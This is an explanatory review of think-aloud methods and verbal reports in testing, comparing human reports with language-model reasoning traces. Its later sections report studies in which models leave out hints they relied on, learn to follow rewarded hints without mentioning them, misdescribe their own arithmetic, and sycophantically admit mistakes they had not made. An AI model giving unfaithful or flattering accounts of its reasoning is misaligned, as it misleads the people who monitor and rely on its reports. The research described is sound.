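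In Lutsyk's study, 66 undergraduates solved four mathematics items while thinking aloud. Their accuracy was related to how comfortable they said they felt, but not to their anxiety. The design was correlational, so the students may have felt comfortable because they were doing well. It still seems wise for interviewers to avoid presenting themselves as experts. Leighton and Lehman also demonstrate a digital tool that collects verbal reports automatically, which could let students give them without an expert present.

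### Thinking aloud as a class

Bostic and colleagues tried an arrangement that needs fewer resources, in which a whole class thinks aloud in pairs. They first interviewed 12 third-graders individually about mathematical word problems. A year later, they worked with two third-grade classes of 16 children each in the same school district. Teachers paired children of similar ability where they could. After a practice problem, the children had six minutes for each item and talked to their partners as they worked. Two researchers and the teacher walked around, listened and took notes without giving hints.

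Class sessions took much less time. Twelve individual sessions of about 20 minutes take four hours, not counting the walk to and from the classroom, while the two classes took about half an hour each. The children also talked more readily in class. Those working alone needed about one reminder per problem, whereas in the class sessions a researcher typically had to remind only one pair during the whole lesson. Several of the children interviewed individually said it felt strange to talk to an adult they had just met.

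Results on the problems were broadly similar in the individual sessions and the classes. Children answered 8% of average-difficulty items correctly alone and 10% in class, and 34% and 44% of easier items. They used a workable strategy on average-difficulty items 50% of the time alone and 63% in class, and on easier items 59% and 57% of the time. None of the differences was statistically significant, but with so few children this is not good evidence that the methods are equivalent. The ten-point gap in correct answers on easier items could be real, and Bostic and colleagues acknowledge that talking to a partner may have helped.

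That possibility matters because children who talk to a partner are not thinking aloud in Ericsson and Simon's sense. They explain, persuade and pick up each other's ideas, which is largely Level 3. If Anna and Ben worked as a pair, he might learn her method halfway through, and their answer would not be the work of either child alone. The researchers also couldn't record every conversation with two cameras. The method looks useful for finding out which strategies children of a given age come up with, and it lets teachers listen. A researcher still needs an individual session to learn how a particular child would have solved an item alone.

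## Does asking for reasoning change the answer?

Asking test-takers to think aloud may change how they solve a problem, an effect researchers call reactivity. To test for it, researchers give the same items to one group that thinks aloud and another that works in silence, then compare the groups' accuracy and times. Across many experiments, thinking aloud has made almost no difference to accuracy on average, though it has helped on some tasks and hurt on others.

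Comparing accuracy and response times can miss a change in method, which is the change that matters most to a test developer. Suppose Ben would normally try the options, but feels awkward admitting this to an adult and uses algebra instead. He still answers 5, perhaps just as quickly, so the experiment shows no reactivity even though the interviewer has recorded a method Ben wouldn't have used alone. Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989), in *The validity of verbal protocols*, accept that equal accuracy and times could hide such a change, because nobody has a perfect record of silent thinking to compare with what people say aloud.

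Eye tracking sometimes provides a partial record of how people reach an answer. In *Does the thinking aloud condition affect the search for pulmonary nodules?* (2012), Littlefair, Brennan and colleagues tracked the eyes of seven academics as they searched 30 chest X-rays for lung nodules, both in silence and while thinking aloud. Accuracy did not differ reliably, but when the academics talked, they took longer to first look at a nodule, and that first look was shorter.

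### The average effect

Fox, Ericsson and Best's 2011 meta-analysis, *Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?*, combined 94 studies with nearly 3,500 participants. The correlation between thinking aloud and performance was −.03. If half of all participants succeed at a task, that means roughly 48.5% of those who think aloud will succeed, against 51.5% of those who stay silent. Ericsson had a stake in the result, because he had argued since 1980 that thinking aloud is harmless. But the figure includes studies that departed from the recommended procedure, where his theory would predict a larger effect on performance.

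People who had to describe or explain their thinking did better than silent controls. Ericsson and Simon (1998), in *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life*, argue that people who have to make themselves understood tend to choose a more orderly method, because it is easier to communicate, and correct themselves as they go. They cite an experiment by Chi and colleagues in which students who had to explain material to themselves remembered and understood more of it than a control group. This supports the distinction between saying a thought aloud (Levels 1 and 2) and explaining it (Level 3).

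An interviewer who asks for reasons may therefore make an algebra item look easier than it will be in the exam. Both kinds of report also tend to slow students down, so think-aloud times are a poor guide to how long students will need.

### Arithmetic, gambles and patterns

Russo and colleagues chose four tasks to test whether the theory could predict where reactivity would occur. In the gambling task, students had to say whether a .32 chance of $6.90 was worth more on average than a .54 chance of $4.30. (The first gamble is worth about $2.21 and the second about $2.32.) In Raven's matrices, a common test of reasoning, people choose the figure that completes a pattern. The times below are averages for correct answers.

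| Task | Effect of thinking aloud on accuracy | Time in silence | Time thinking aloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between gambles | +20 percentage points | 33.8 seconds | 41.2 seconds |
| Adding three three-digit numbers mentally | −14 percentage points | 14.8 seconds | 15.9 seconds |
| Solving five-letter anagrams | No reliable change | 14.2 seconds | 20.4 seconds |
| Raven's matrices | No reliable change | 35.8 seconds | 38.4 seconds |

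The loss on addition was not very surprising, because Ericsson and Simon had warned that talking could disrupt tasks that fill short-term memory, and these students had to keep running totals in their heads. But their theory gave no reason to expect a change on the gambles, which people can think about in words and numbers. Raven's matrices seemed more vulnerable because students had to translate figures into words, yet accuracy on them did not fall.

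Russo and colleagues suggest that students did the tedious multiplication instead of estimating because they knew the experimenter would hear their mistakes. Hearing their own partial results may also have helped them remember. Russo and colleagues acknowledge that these are guesses made after the fact. The experiment had 24 students, but each did a given task in only one condition, so every accuracy figure comes from 270 answers by six people.

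Asking for reports afterwards did not avoid the problem. When students worked in silence but knew they would have to describe their thinking later, their accuracy mostly changed in the same direction as that of students who talked throughout. Russo and colleagues conclude that researchers should include a silent control group instead of relying on theory to predict on which tasks asking for reports will change performance.

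Thinking aloud did raise older adults' scores on the task where those students showed no effect. In *How to gain eleven IQ points in ten minutes* (2010), Fox and Charness compared 30 younger and 31 older adults, then repeated the experiment with 30 older adults whose average age was 73. Thinking aloud improved the older adults' scores on Raven's matrices by 0.73 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.92 in the second. The smaller gain is equivalent to the title's eleven IQ points, since a standard deviation is 15 points on an IQ scale. Double and Birney (2019), in *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition*, point out that younger adults did not benefit, and that older adults did no better on mental multiplication, word pairs or comparing cubes. Fox and Charness tested whether talking helps older people ignore irrelevant information and found no evidence that it does. A psychologist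 who used think-alouds to learn why older people score poorly on the matrices would therefore be observing them when they perform better than usual.

Reading graphs is closer to an ordinary school task. Ali and Peebles (2013), in *Reactivity effects of concurrent verbalisation during a graph comprehension task*, gave 60 psychology students six line graphs, each relating three variables, such as maize yield, plant density and nitrogen level. Students who studied the graphs in silence before describing them interpreted more of them correctly than students who thought aloud. A third group thought aloud alone in the room, and a fourth thought aloud and then summarised. Both groups also ranked well below the silent one, so the experimenter's presence is an unlikely explanation. Ali and Peebles call the result definitive, which is too strong for groups of 15, especially since they report only one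 significant pairwise difference, between silence and ordinary thinking aloud.

### Insight problems and Ericsson's reply

The best-known evidence against thinking aloud comes from insight problems, where the obvious approach fails and the solution tends to come suddenly. In one such problem, ten coins form a triangle with rows of one, two, three and four, and the solver must make it point the other way by moving only three coins.

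In the first experiment in *Thoughts Beyond Words*, Schooler, Ohlsson and Brooks (1993) interrupted students two minutes into each problem. Some had to write down how they had been trying to solve it, while others did a crossword. The writers solved 36% of the problems and the crossword group 46%. In a second experiment, the figures were 37% and 48%. Students who were not interrupted solved 51%, so the crossword group's advantage over the writers did not come from having a rest.

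The students who wrote had to describe their strategies, so these two experiments tested more than thinking aloud. Schooler and colleagues then ran two others in which students simply said whatever crossed their minds. In the last one, among students who received no hint, talking lowered the share of insight problems solved by 35 percentage points but made little difference on problems that yield to step-by-step logic. When students were told to look for a new approach if they got stuck, talking lowered the share solved for both kinds of problem, by 22 and 29 points.

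Schooler and colleagues think talking draws attention to whatever is easy to put into words and away from a search through memory that people can't report. On this view, the hint did harm because it made students search their memories on the logical problems too. The 35-point gap is probably larger than it would be for insight problems in general, because the experimenters kept the three problems that had shown the strongest effects in their earlier experiments.

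Ericsson attributes such findings to the instructions. In *Towards a procedure for eliciting verbal expression of non‐verbal experience without reactivity* (2002), he discusses related experiments in which people who described a face were later worse at recognising it. They had to describe every feature in as much detail as possible for five minutes, which is very different from voicing thoughts as they occur. His objection also applies to the students who had to write down their strategies.

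Objecting to the instructions works less well against the later insight experiments, whose instructions were close to the standard ones. *Verbalization and problem solving* (Gilhooly, Fioratou and Henretty, 2010) reports that Ericsson and Simon objected to the script because it asked students to voice "anything you read". Students might therefore have reread the problem more often and become more attached to their first interpretation. This is possible, but it would take another experiment to show it. Fleck and Weisberg gave people more practice in thinking aloud and found no effect on a classic insight problem. They had only 34 people talking and 18 silent, but Weisberg later found no effect on three more problems with 55 people in each group.

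### Why a zero average can hide opposite effects

Gilhooly and colleagues noticed that at least two of Schooler's three insight problems were spatial, while the comparison problems were mostly verbal. Talking may therefore have interfered with picturing things rather than with insight. They gave 32 problems to 80 students, half of whom thought aloud. The problems were divided equally among spatial insight, verbal insight, spatial non-insight and verbal non-insight.

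Thinking aloud had no significant effect overall. But students who thought aloud did worse on 14 of the 16 spatial problems and on only 3 of the 16 verbal ones, where talking seemed to help a little. Whether a problem required insight hardly mattered, since they did worse on 9 of the 16 insight problems and 8 of the 16 others. Only three of the 32 differences were statistically significant on their own, so the evidence comes from the pattern across problems.

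A more recent experiment seems to favour Schooler, but has the same weakness. For *Dissociable Effects of Verbalization on Solving Insight and Non-Insight Problems* (2025), Macchi, Poli and Caravona gave 120 students one problem each. Talking made it harder to move one line in a five-line drawing of a deer so that the deer turned, and much easier to work out which numbers the letters in a sum stood for. The deer problem is both a spatial problem and an insight problem, so the experiment can't show which feature matters. The students also had to explain their procedure, and Ericsson would expect explaining to help with the sum.

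An average effect across tasks gives test developers little reassurance. Suppose talking lowers success by ten points on every spatial item and raises it by ten on every verbal item. On a test with equal numbers of both, the average effect is zero. But a developer who tries out only the spatial items will see students do worse than they would in silence, and may rewrite items that were fine.

Opposite effects can also occur among people doing the same task. In an experiment by Double and Birney, people rated their confidence after each of Raven's matrices. Giving these ratings raised the scores of people who were confident of their reasoning and lowered the scores of those who were not. In *Comparing Eye-Tracking and Verbal Reports in L2 Reading Process Research*, ten second-language readers said how giving verbal reports had affected them. Four noticed no effect, one said it had only hindered,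 and five said it had helped, though three of those five also mentioned drawbacks.

A small study may fail to detect a real effect of thinking aloud. If 40 people think aloud, 40 stay silent and half of each group solve an item, the result is compatible with a true effect of up to about 22 percentage points in either direction. In *Reconceptualizing Reactivity of Think-Alouds and Eye Tracking* (2015), Godfroid and Spino argue that researchers who want to show that thinking aloud is harmless need equivalence tests. In these tests, researchers decide in advance how large an effect would matter, then check whether the data rule out an effect that large.

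### What changes when a model writes its steps

If Anna stops talking halfway through solving 3x + 7 = 22, she will probably still get 5, because she does most of the work in her head. A language model normally can't keep working silently like this. It produces text one piece at a time, with a roughly fixed number of processing steps for each piece, and everything it has written so far becomes input for the next. To multiply 17 by 45, a model can write 7 × 45 = 315 and 10 × 45 = 450, and then add the two results. If it must answer at once, it has to do the whole calculation before it writes the first digit.

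Researchers can compare a model's accuracy with and without written steps, much as they compare people who think aloud with people who work silently. Removing the steps takes away part of the model's computation, whereas a person who stays silent still thinks in more or less the same way. The loss in accuracy therefore measures how much the model needed the written steps.

In 2024, the effect of asking a model for its reasoning depended heavily on the subject. In *To CoT or not to CoT?* (CoT stands for chain of thought), Sprague, Yin and colleagues reviewed more than 100 papers and ran 14 models on 20 sets of questions. In the papers they reviewed, written reasoning improved accuracy by about 14 percentage points on symbolic tasks and 12 on mathematics, but made little difference in most other areas. On the MMLU benchmark, as much as 95% of the gain came from items where the question or the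 model's response contained an equals sign. Written reasoning should therefore have helped with an item such as 3x + 7 = 22.

In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, also from 2024, Liu, Geng and colleagues tested models on six tasks from psychology on which deliberation makes people worse, including a version of the face recognition experiment. Written reasoning lowered models' accuracy on three of them: recognising faces, learning the hidden rules behind strings of letters, and learning categories that have exceptions. The largest drop was 36 percentage points, but this came from comparing a model that always reasoned in writing with a different one that answered directly, so the writing may not account for all of it. On the other three tasks, written reasoning did no harm or helped. Liu and colleagues attribute the harm deliberation does to people on these three to limits, such as a small working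 memory, that models don't share.

Those results come from older models, which mostly wrote out their reasoning only if someone asked. Many later models do so by default. For *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (2025), Meincke, Mollick and colleagues tested the effect of also telling such models to think step by step. Accuracy improved little, if at all, and answers took longer. This test is closer to the human experiment because the models could reason as usual in both conditions, and the result is much like what Fox, Ericsson and Best found for people.

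A model may still write out its steps when its reasoning trace is switched off. In *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025), Ma, He and colleagues filled in a model's trace with a sentence saying that the thinking was finished, and the model then wrote out a worked solution. With a limit of about 700 tokens (short pieces of text) per attempt, it solved 51% of a set of competition problems this way, against 29% when it also wrote the trace, probably because the trace often used up the tokens before the model reached an answer.

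A stricter test is to have the model answer without writing any working. In December 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, published *Measuring no CoT math time horizon*. He found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, answering immediately, could solve about half of the mathematics problems that would take a typical entrant in a selective American school competition three and a half minutes. This figure is approximate because the model itself estimated the human times. The length of problem that successive models could solve without writing, measured in human time, had doubled about every nine months.

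Greenblatt also found that recent models answering without written reasoning did better when he repeated the problem several times or put a meaningless string of numbers after it. The extra text contained no reasoning, but it gave the models more processing before the answer. Therefore, if a model does better when it writes a trace, this does not prove that the particular steps in the trace produced the answer.

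### Thinking aloud, explaining or scratch paper

Of the three human procedures, a reasoning trace most resembles working on scratch paper. A student who writes down 315 and 450 no longer has to remember them, and can add them later or notice that one is wrong. Ericsson and Simon mention that many scientists consider writing the most effective way to develop their ideas, because they can criticise a thought once it is on the page. A model can likewise correct an earlier line in its trace. Thinking aloud is a poor match, because it is useful to a researcher only if the talking doesn't affect the work.

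Traces also resemble explanations in some ways. Models learn from text that people wrote for readers, and a trace often sets out a tidy textbook method. A trace is most likely to serve mainly as an explanation when the item is easy for the model. A strong model can solve 3x + 7 = 22 without writing out the steps, just as Anna could solve it in her head and write down the subtraction only because her teacher gives marks for working.

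Before treating a trace as evidence of how a model solved an item, a researcher can have the model answer the item many times without writing anything first. If it is nearly always right, it did not need the written steps, and they may be little more than an explanation for the reader. If it usually fails without the steps and succeeds with them, writing them is probably part of how it gets the answer. The researcher can then change an intermediate number in the trace, say from 315 to 325, and see whether the final answer changes from 765 to 775.

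## When are verbal reports wrong about how an answer was reached?

A verbal report is wrong if it omits a step that took place or fabricates one that didn't. Russo and colleagues consider fabrication the more serious error in most cases, because researchers then analyse the invented step as if it were real. One sentence can contain both errors. If Ben solved 3x + 7 = 22 by substituting the answer options into it and then says "I took away seven and divided by three", he has omitted the substitution and fabricated the algebra.

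Researchers need evidence from outside the report to detect either error. To find an omission, they have to show that something the person didn't mention affected the answer. They might add a cue to the item for a random half of the students, see whether it changes the answers, and check whether anyone mentions it. To find a fabrication, they have to show that the reported step didn't happen or made no difference. For example, Ben may have answered too quickly to have done the algebra.

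Randomly assigning a cue can show that it influenced a group's answers, but seldom shows which members it influenced. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which 81 students memorised word pairs. One pair, "ocean" and "moon", made students more likely to say "Tide" when they later had to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, the share of students giving the answer the cue was meant to prompt rose from 10% to 20%. Students almost never gave the word pairs as a reason. They said instead that Tide was the best-known detergent or that their mother used it. But about half of the cued students who gave the target answer would have given it anyway, so some of these explanations may have been correct.

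### Nisbett and Wilson's case against verbal reports

Nisbett and Wilson argue that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements and solutions. Someone who is asked for a reason looks for a plausible cause, much as a stranger would, and may mistake this for remembering.

Their best example from problem solving is an experiment Norman Maier published in 1931. Two cords hung from the ceiling of a room full of poles, clamps, pliers and extension cords. People had to tie the ends of the cords together, but couldn't reach one while holding the other. They easily found three solutions, such as lengthening one cord with an extension cord, and after each one Maier asked for another. Most people couldn't find the fourth by themselves. After they had been stuck for several minutes, Maier wandered past and casually set a cord swinging. Typically within 45 seconds,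 they tied a weight to one cord, swung it like a pendulum, fetched the other cord and caught the first as it came back.

Maier immediately asked how they had got the idea. "It just dawned on me," said one. A psychology professor described imagining monkeys swinging from trees. Even after persistent questioning, just under a third mentioned the swinging cord. Some people had also seen Maier twirl a weight on a cord, which he had found did not help people solve the problem. All of them said that the twirling had helped and the swinging cord had not.

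If people work out the reasons for their judgments as a stranger would, a stranger should identify those reasons equally well. Nisbett and Bellows tested this by asking women to read a long job application from a woman who wanted to be a counsellor. The researchers varied five details, including whether the applicant was attractive, had excellent grades or had spilled coffee at her interview. The readers rated her and said how each detail had affected their ratings. Other women, who saw no application, estimated how such details would affect their own judgments.

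For judgments of the applicant's intelligence, the readers' reports correlated 0.94 with the actual effects, and the outsiders' estimates correlated 0.98. For judgments of how much they liked her, how sympathetic she seemed and how flexible she seemed, the readers' correlations were −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11, and the outsiders did about as badly. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that an accurate report is evidence of self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess.

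This is a good standard, but the experiment only weakly supports the claim that people fail to meet it. Each correlation compares averages for only five details, so a correlation near zero doesn't rule out a strong relationship. Smith and Miller objected in 1978 that the statistical tests were inappropriate, and found clear evidence of self-knowledge when they reanalysed the data.

Nisbett and Wilson also acknowledge that they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions were no better than their participants' reports. In one study, 52 people judged the quality of four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one, yet nobody mentioned position, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked. Some may have denied it to avoid looking foolish. A student who favours the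 last option on a multiple-choice item could do the same.

### What Ericsson and Simon's reply rescues

Ericsson and Simon accept most of these findings but argue that many of the questions concerned things the participants had never attended to. Some participants had to explain why they had behaved differently from people in a group they had never met, and others had to say how they would have reacted to a passage they hadn't read. They could not have answered these questions by remembering their own thinking.

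Ericsson and Simon also object to delays between the task and the question. This objection is weaker, since Nisbett and Wilson say that researchers usually asked immediately, often within seconds.

Ericsson and Simon point out a detail of Maier's experiment that others tend to overlook. Everyone who described reaching the pendulum solution in more than one step also reported the hint. Those who didn't report it said the solution had come all at once, so the hint may have triggered the idea without producing any intermediate thought they could remember. This would explain why they didn't mention the hint. It also suggests why people settled on an explanation when Maier kept asking, though the useless hint was still not a correct one.

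The reply holds for reports of the steps people are attending to. In a card-sorting experiment by Dulany and O'Connell, people stated the rule they were using on each trial and then placed a card. The placement contradicted what they had said on only 11 of 34,408 trials. Stating the rule first may have encouraged them to follow it, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that such statements are just made up. Nisbett and Wilson themselves accept that people know what they are attending to, what they plan to do and the intermediate results of their thinking. They add that their studies don't show what people could report if a researcher interrupted the process or told them in advance to watch it. An ordinary think-aloud already avoids much of the delay between thinking and reporting.

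If Anna says "twenty-two minus seven, fifteen" while solving the equation, neither side has much reason to doubt her. But the reply concedes that she can't report a cause she never noticed. If she doesn't mention the order of the options, that is no evidence that the order had no effect, and a denial would be hardly better evidence.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) defends introspection on related grounds, arguing that sceptics who cite the stockings study confuse the process of deciding with its psychological causes. A shopper could be aware of comparing the stockings without knowing that their position affected the comparison. This seems right, but it doesn't much help an interviewer who wants to know why a student chose option C.

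### Reports from memory

Russo and colleagues compared what students said while thinking aloud with what they said immediately after solving similar problems in silence. Some students saw only their answer when they recalled their thinking, while others saw the problem again.

Students who reported their thinking afterward, seeing only their answer, made 25% fewer statements on mental addition and 74% fewer on Raven's matrices than students who thought aloud. On addition, they made 82% fewer statements about the first inferences but only 30% fewer about the last ones. Researchers may therefore lose most of the early steps after even a short delay.

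Seeing the problem again had the opposite effect on addition. Students made 13.3 statements per problem, compared with 10.1 while thinking aloud. (The article's text describes this as a decrease, but its figures show an increase.) Russo and colleagues suspect that students reconstructed some of the steps from the page, which is easy with a sum that everyone does column by column, but they could not identify any statement as false. The comparison also treats thinking aloud as the accurate record. Students who were struggling to keep running totals in their heads may not have said everything they thought, so the extra statements could include real steps missing from the think-aloud reports.

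Experiments on choice blindness identify fabrications more directly. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005), people looked at pairs of photographs and chose the more attractive face. The experimenters sometimes secretly swapped the photographs, then showed people the face they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. Many didn't notice the swap and gave reasons as detailed and confident as those for faces they had really chosen. Johansson told the British Psychological Society that later interviews confirmed people had missed the swaps and weren't simply afraid to mention them.

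*Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall, 2010) reports similar results with jam and tea. People chose between two samples, then were asked to taste or smell their choice again and explain it, but were sometimes given the other sample instead. They detected no more than a third of these swaps overall, and no more than half even when the jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

If someone praises a feature that only the rejected face has, that feature can't have been the reason for the choice. A remark about a nice smile is less clear, because both faces may have one. *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2006) presents the method as a way to continue Nisbett and Wilson's work. The method shows how readily people can produce a reason, but not how often they do so when nobody has deceived them. An interviewer could cause the same problem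 by accident. If she misreads an answer sheet and asks a student who chose B why he chose C, he may well give a reason for choosing C.

### Children and adults doing arithmetic

In arithmetic, researchers can also catch false reports because some methods take much longer than others. To find 18 + 5 − 5, a child can add and subtract, or notice that the two fives cancel out and say "18". In 1998 Siegler and Stern gave such problems to German second-graders once a week for eight weeks, and asked after each answer how the child had found it. *From Unconscious to Conscious Insights* (Siegler, 2006) describes the results for the 31 children who hadn't used the shortcut in the first session.

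Siegler and Stern looked for trials on which a child answered within four seconds, showed no sign of calculating, and still claimed to have added and subtracted. Almost 90% of the children had at least one such trial before they first reported the shortcut. Answer times fell abruptly, from an average of 12 seconds on the three trials before a child's first such answer to less than three seconds on that answer. Among children who had practised only problems that the shortcut could solve, these mismatches made up 80% of the three trials just before the first report of the shortcut.

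Siegler concludes that the children discovered the shortcut unconsciously. The solution times are good evidence that the reports were wrong, but weaker evidence of why. Perhaps the children knew what they had done but said they had added because they thought a proper answer required it. Most of them reported the shortcut within five trials, so they had the words for it, but growing confidence that the adult would approve could also explain the delay. Another possible explanation comes from Siegler's computer model, in which a child can describe a method only after using it for enough time in total, so a method that takes two seconds needs more repetitions than one that takes twelve.

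A few children in the study reported using the shortcut but had taken more than four seconds. They had usually started to add the first two numbers and then stopped, but they didn't mention the false start.

Adults' reports may be wrong about even simpler sums. Most psychologists have assumed that adults remember the answer to a sum like 3 + 2. Uittenhove, Thevenot and Barrouillet, in *Fast automated counting procedures in addition problem solving*, discuss evidence that adults instead count, so quickly and automatically that they mistake it for remembering. If this interpretation is right, an adult who says "I just knew it" is honest but wrong. The usual view could still be correct, though, in which case the report would be accurate.

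The researcher's instructions can also influence which method people report. In *Telling Stories* (2001), Kirk and Ashcraft gave adults instructions that favoured either remembering answers or working them out, and the reports shifted accordingly. Some people may have changed their method, as happens with other requests for reports. Either way, the percentage who say they remembered can't be generalised to all adults. *Individual strategy ratings improve the control for task difficulty effects* warns against comparing such percentages between studies for this reason, although the ratings predicted performance well in its own sample. *Unraveling latent cognitive, metacognitive, strategic, and affective processes underlying children’s problem-solving* says that the experimenter's expectations can also bias reports, and that young children's reports are particularly unreliable.

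Even so, children's reports are often useful. In *Third graders’ verbal reports of multiplication strategy use*, 106 Dutch children described how they had solved simple multiplication problems. Their reports largely fitted the known patterns of speed, accuracy and errors for each method. This suggests that such reports can show which methods a group uses, but they could fit these patterns even if some individual reports were false.

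### Hints that models don't mention

Researchers have given language models a test much like Maier's. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions. One hint was a statement that a professor favoured a particular option, and another was the answer itself, placed in data attached to the question. When a model chose the hinted option with the hint but a different one without it, the researchers checked whether its reasoning trace acknowledged using the hint. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time.

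This design has an advantage over the human experiments because a researcher can give a model the same question twice without the model remembering the first attempt. Maier couldn't find out whether the same person would have thought of the pendulum without the swinging cord. Models sometimes change their answers at random, so Chen and colleagues adjusted the rates for that. Both models date from early 2025, so the rates may not hold for current ones.

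Traces that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. Some of the traces without the hint gave long arguments for the hinted option, as if those arguments had decided the answer. But nobody had asked the models what influenced them, so they hadn't answered a question about the hint, just as a student who copies from a neighbour and then writes out a justification hasn't answered a question about copying.

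In another experiment, Chen and colleagues trained a model on questions where following a hint to a wrong answer earned a reward. The model learned to follow the hints more than 99% of the time, but in five of the six set-ups it mentioned them in fewer than 2% of cases. The reward depended on the answer, so mentioning the hint did not increase it.

Ericsson and Simon's defence is hard to apply to these cases. A person may leave out a cue because they never noticed it or have forgotten it. The hint, however, was in the model's input the whole time it was writing the trace, so forgetting doesn't explain the omission.

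### How a model explains a sum

Anthropic researchers also found that a model gave a false account of its own arithmetic. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the computation estimated the sum, another computed the last digit, 5, and combining the two gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

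The model's report resembles that of an adult who counts quickly but reports remembering the answer, though the cause is probably different. The adult may once have attended to the counting and then practised until it became automatic. The model learned to add and learned to explain addition from text that people had written, and nothing required its explanation to match its method. The tracing method is incomplete, and its developers got a satisfying picture for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. In this case, they also checked parts of the account by changing the model's internal activity and observing the effect on its answer.

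Nisbett and Wilson's comparison with outsiders can also test whether models ever report on themselves better than an outsider could. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder, Chua and colleagues trained one model to predict its own behaviour and a second model to predict the first one's, using the same records. The first model predicted itself better than the second did on simple tasks, but they found no such advantage on more complex ones. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025), Song, Hu and Mahowald found that what a model said about sentences matched its own internal probabilities no better than it matched those of a very similar model.

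Lindsey tried a more direct test in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). He inserted the activity pattern for a concept into a model and asked whether it noticed anything unusual. In the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. This is some evidence that the model can access an internal state, but a report of a planted concept is much easier to verify than an account of how the model solved an equation.

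Models can also do some reasoning without writing it down, so a reader can't recover every step from the trace, even if the written part is accurate.

If the model is questioned afterwards, leading questions can distort its report. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that models often admitted to mistakes they hadn't made when a user questioned a correct answer. An interviewer who asks "Did you just guess?" may therefore get a yes from a model as easily as from a child, even if the answer wasn't a guess.

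The table sets out five conditions under which reports tend to fail. Most apply to people and models, but for different reasons.

| Condition | Holds for | Cause in people | Cause in models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic steps | Both | Practice makes steps too fast to notice | Much of the computation never becomes text, even on unfamiliar items |
| Unattended causes | People; models show a similar omission | The person never noticed the cause or its effect | The cause may be in the input throughout, but the model doesn't write about it |
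| Delay | People; models only if text is missing | Memories fade, and people fill the gaps | Text in the input doesn't fade, but a system may remove the trace before anyone asks about it |
| Leading questions | Both | People use the suggestion to fill a gap, or want to please the interviewer | Training may have rewarded agreement with the user |
| Pressure to look reasonable | Both | People want to avoid seeming foolish or dishonest | Training may reward convincing explanations, or reward answers regardless of what the trace discloses |

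## How are transcripts coded, and how reliable are the codes?

Coding means labeling each part of a transcript so that researchers can compare what many people said. Before coding, someone has to turn the recording into text and decide whether to keep pauses, which might show where a test-taker gave up on a method. Speech recognition is faster than typing but makes its own mistakes. For example, OpenAI's Whisper often turns silence into phrases such as "Thank you".

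The researcher then cuts the text into segments and gives each one a code. Here each segment is a clause:

| What Ben said | Code |
|---|---|
| Three x plus seven is twenty-two. | Reading |
| I could take away the seven. | Algebra |
| Or I just try them. | Trying options |
| Three gives sixteen. | Trying options |
| That's too small. | Trying options |
| Five gives twenty-two. | Trying options |
| So it's five. | Answering |

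The last step is to count the codes or study their order. Four of the seven segments (57%) are about trying options and one (14%) is about algebra. Their order also shows that Ben thought of algebra first and then dropped it.

### How the choice of segment changes the counts

A researcher who segments by idea would join "Three gives sixteen" to "That's too small", because together they make one test of an option, and would also join "Five gives twenty-two" to "So it's five". Ben's report would then have five segments, three (60%) about trying options and one (20%) about algebra. Another researcher might divide the report into episodes, which are longer stretches of work with a single purpose. There would be two episodes, getting started and trying the options, and neither would be coded as algebra.

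A researcher can code whole episodes to find out which method gave Ben his answer, but must code clauses or ideas to learn whether he knew that algebra was possible. Percentages from studies that divided transcripts into different segments are not comparable, even if the codes have the same names.

On a computer-based task, coders can divide the transcript at each of the student's actions. Zhang, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Gaming the System by Analyzing Self-Regulated Learning in Think-Aloud Protocols*, recorded ten students using a chemistry tutor. They merged everything a student said between consecutive actions, such as entering a number or asking for a hint, into one segment. They then compared periods in which students were "gaming" the tutor, by guessing systematically or overusing hints, with the rest. While gaming, students planned less, but they often said more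 and were more likely to notice errors, which are signs of thinking that might not have been visible from the clicks alone.

### Where the codes come from

Some researchers fix their codes before reading any transcripts. Zhang and colleagues took four codes from a theory of how learners manage their own work: processing information, planning, enacting a plan and realising errors. A fixed scheme lets researchers test a prediction and compare studies, but it has no codes for responses they didn't expect. At least 41% of the utterances in Zhang's chemistry study fitted none of the four codes. Wang's fixed scheme, based on the solution paths that test developers expected, also left many students unclassified.

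Other researchers draw the codes from the transcripts by grouping similar statements and defining each group. This would give Ben's method a code even if the item's developers had never thought of it. The scheme may fit those particular transcripts too well, so researchers should test it on new ones.

Most projects mix the two approaches. Hammer and Berland's *Confusing claims for data* describes a study in which Berland and Reiser began with separate codes for evidence and inference in students' writing. In many passages they couldn't reliably tell the two apart, so they instead coded whether the student had kept them distinct. They found that students who did so were more likely to include persuasive statements.

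Coders should not know whether the answer was right. If they know that Ben got the item right, they may read "I could take away the seven" as a step he carried out, because they see algebra as the proper way to reach 5. If he had chosen 15, they might call the same words a failed attempt. A finding that successful students use more algebra would then partly reflect the coders' expectations. Hiding the score is easy, but students often say their answer aloud, so a careful researcher may also remove the final segment before anyone codes the method.

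### Percentage agreement and kappa

To check that the codes don't depend on who applies them, two people code the same segments independently. Percentage agreement is the share of segments to which they give the same code. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, and Cohen's kappa tries to correct for this:

kappa = (po − pe) / (1 − pe)

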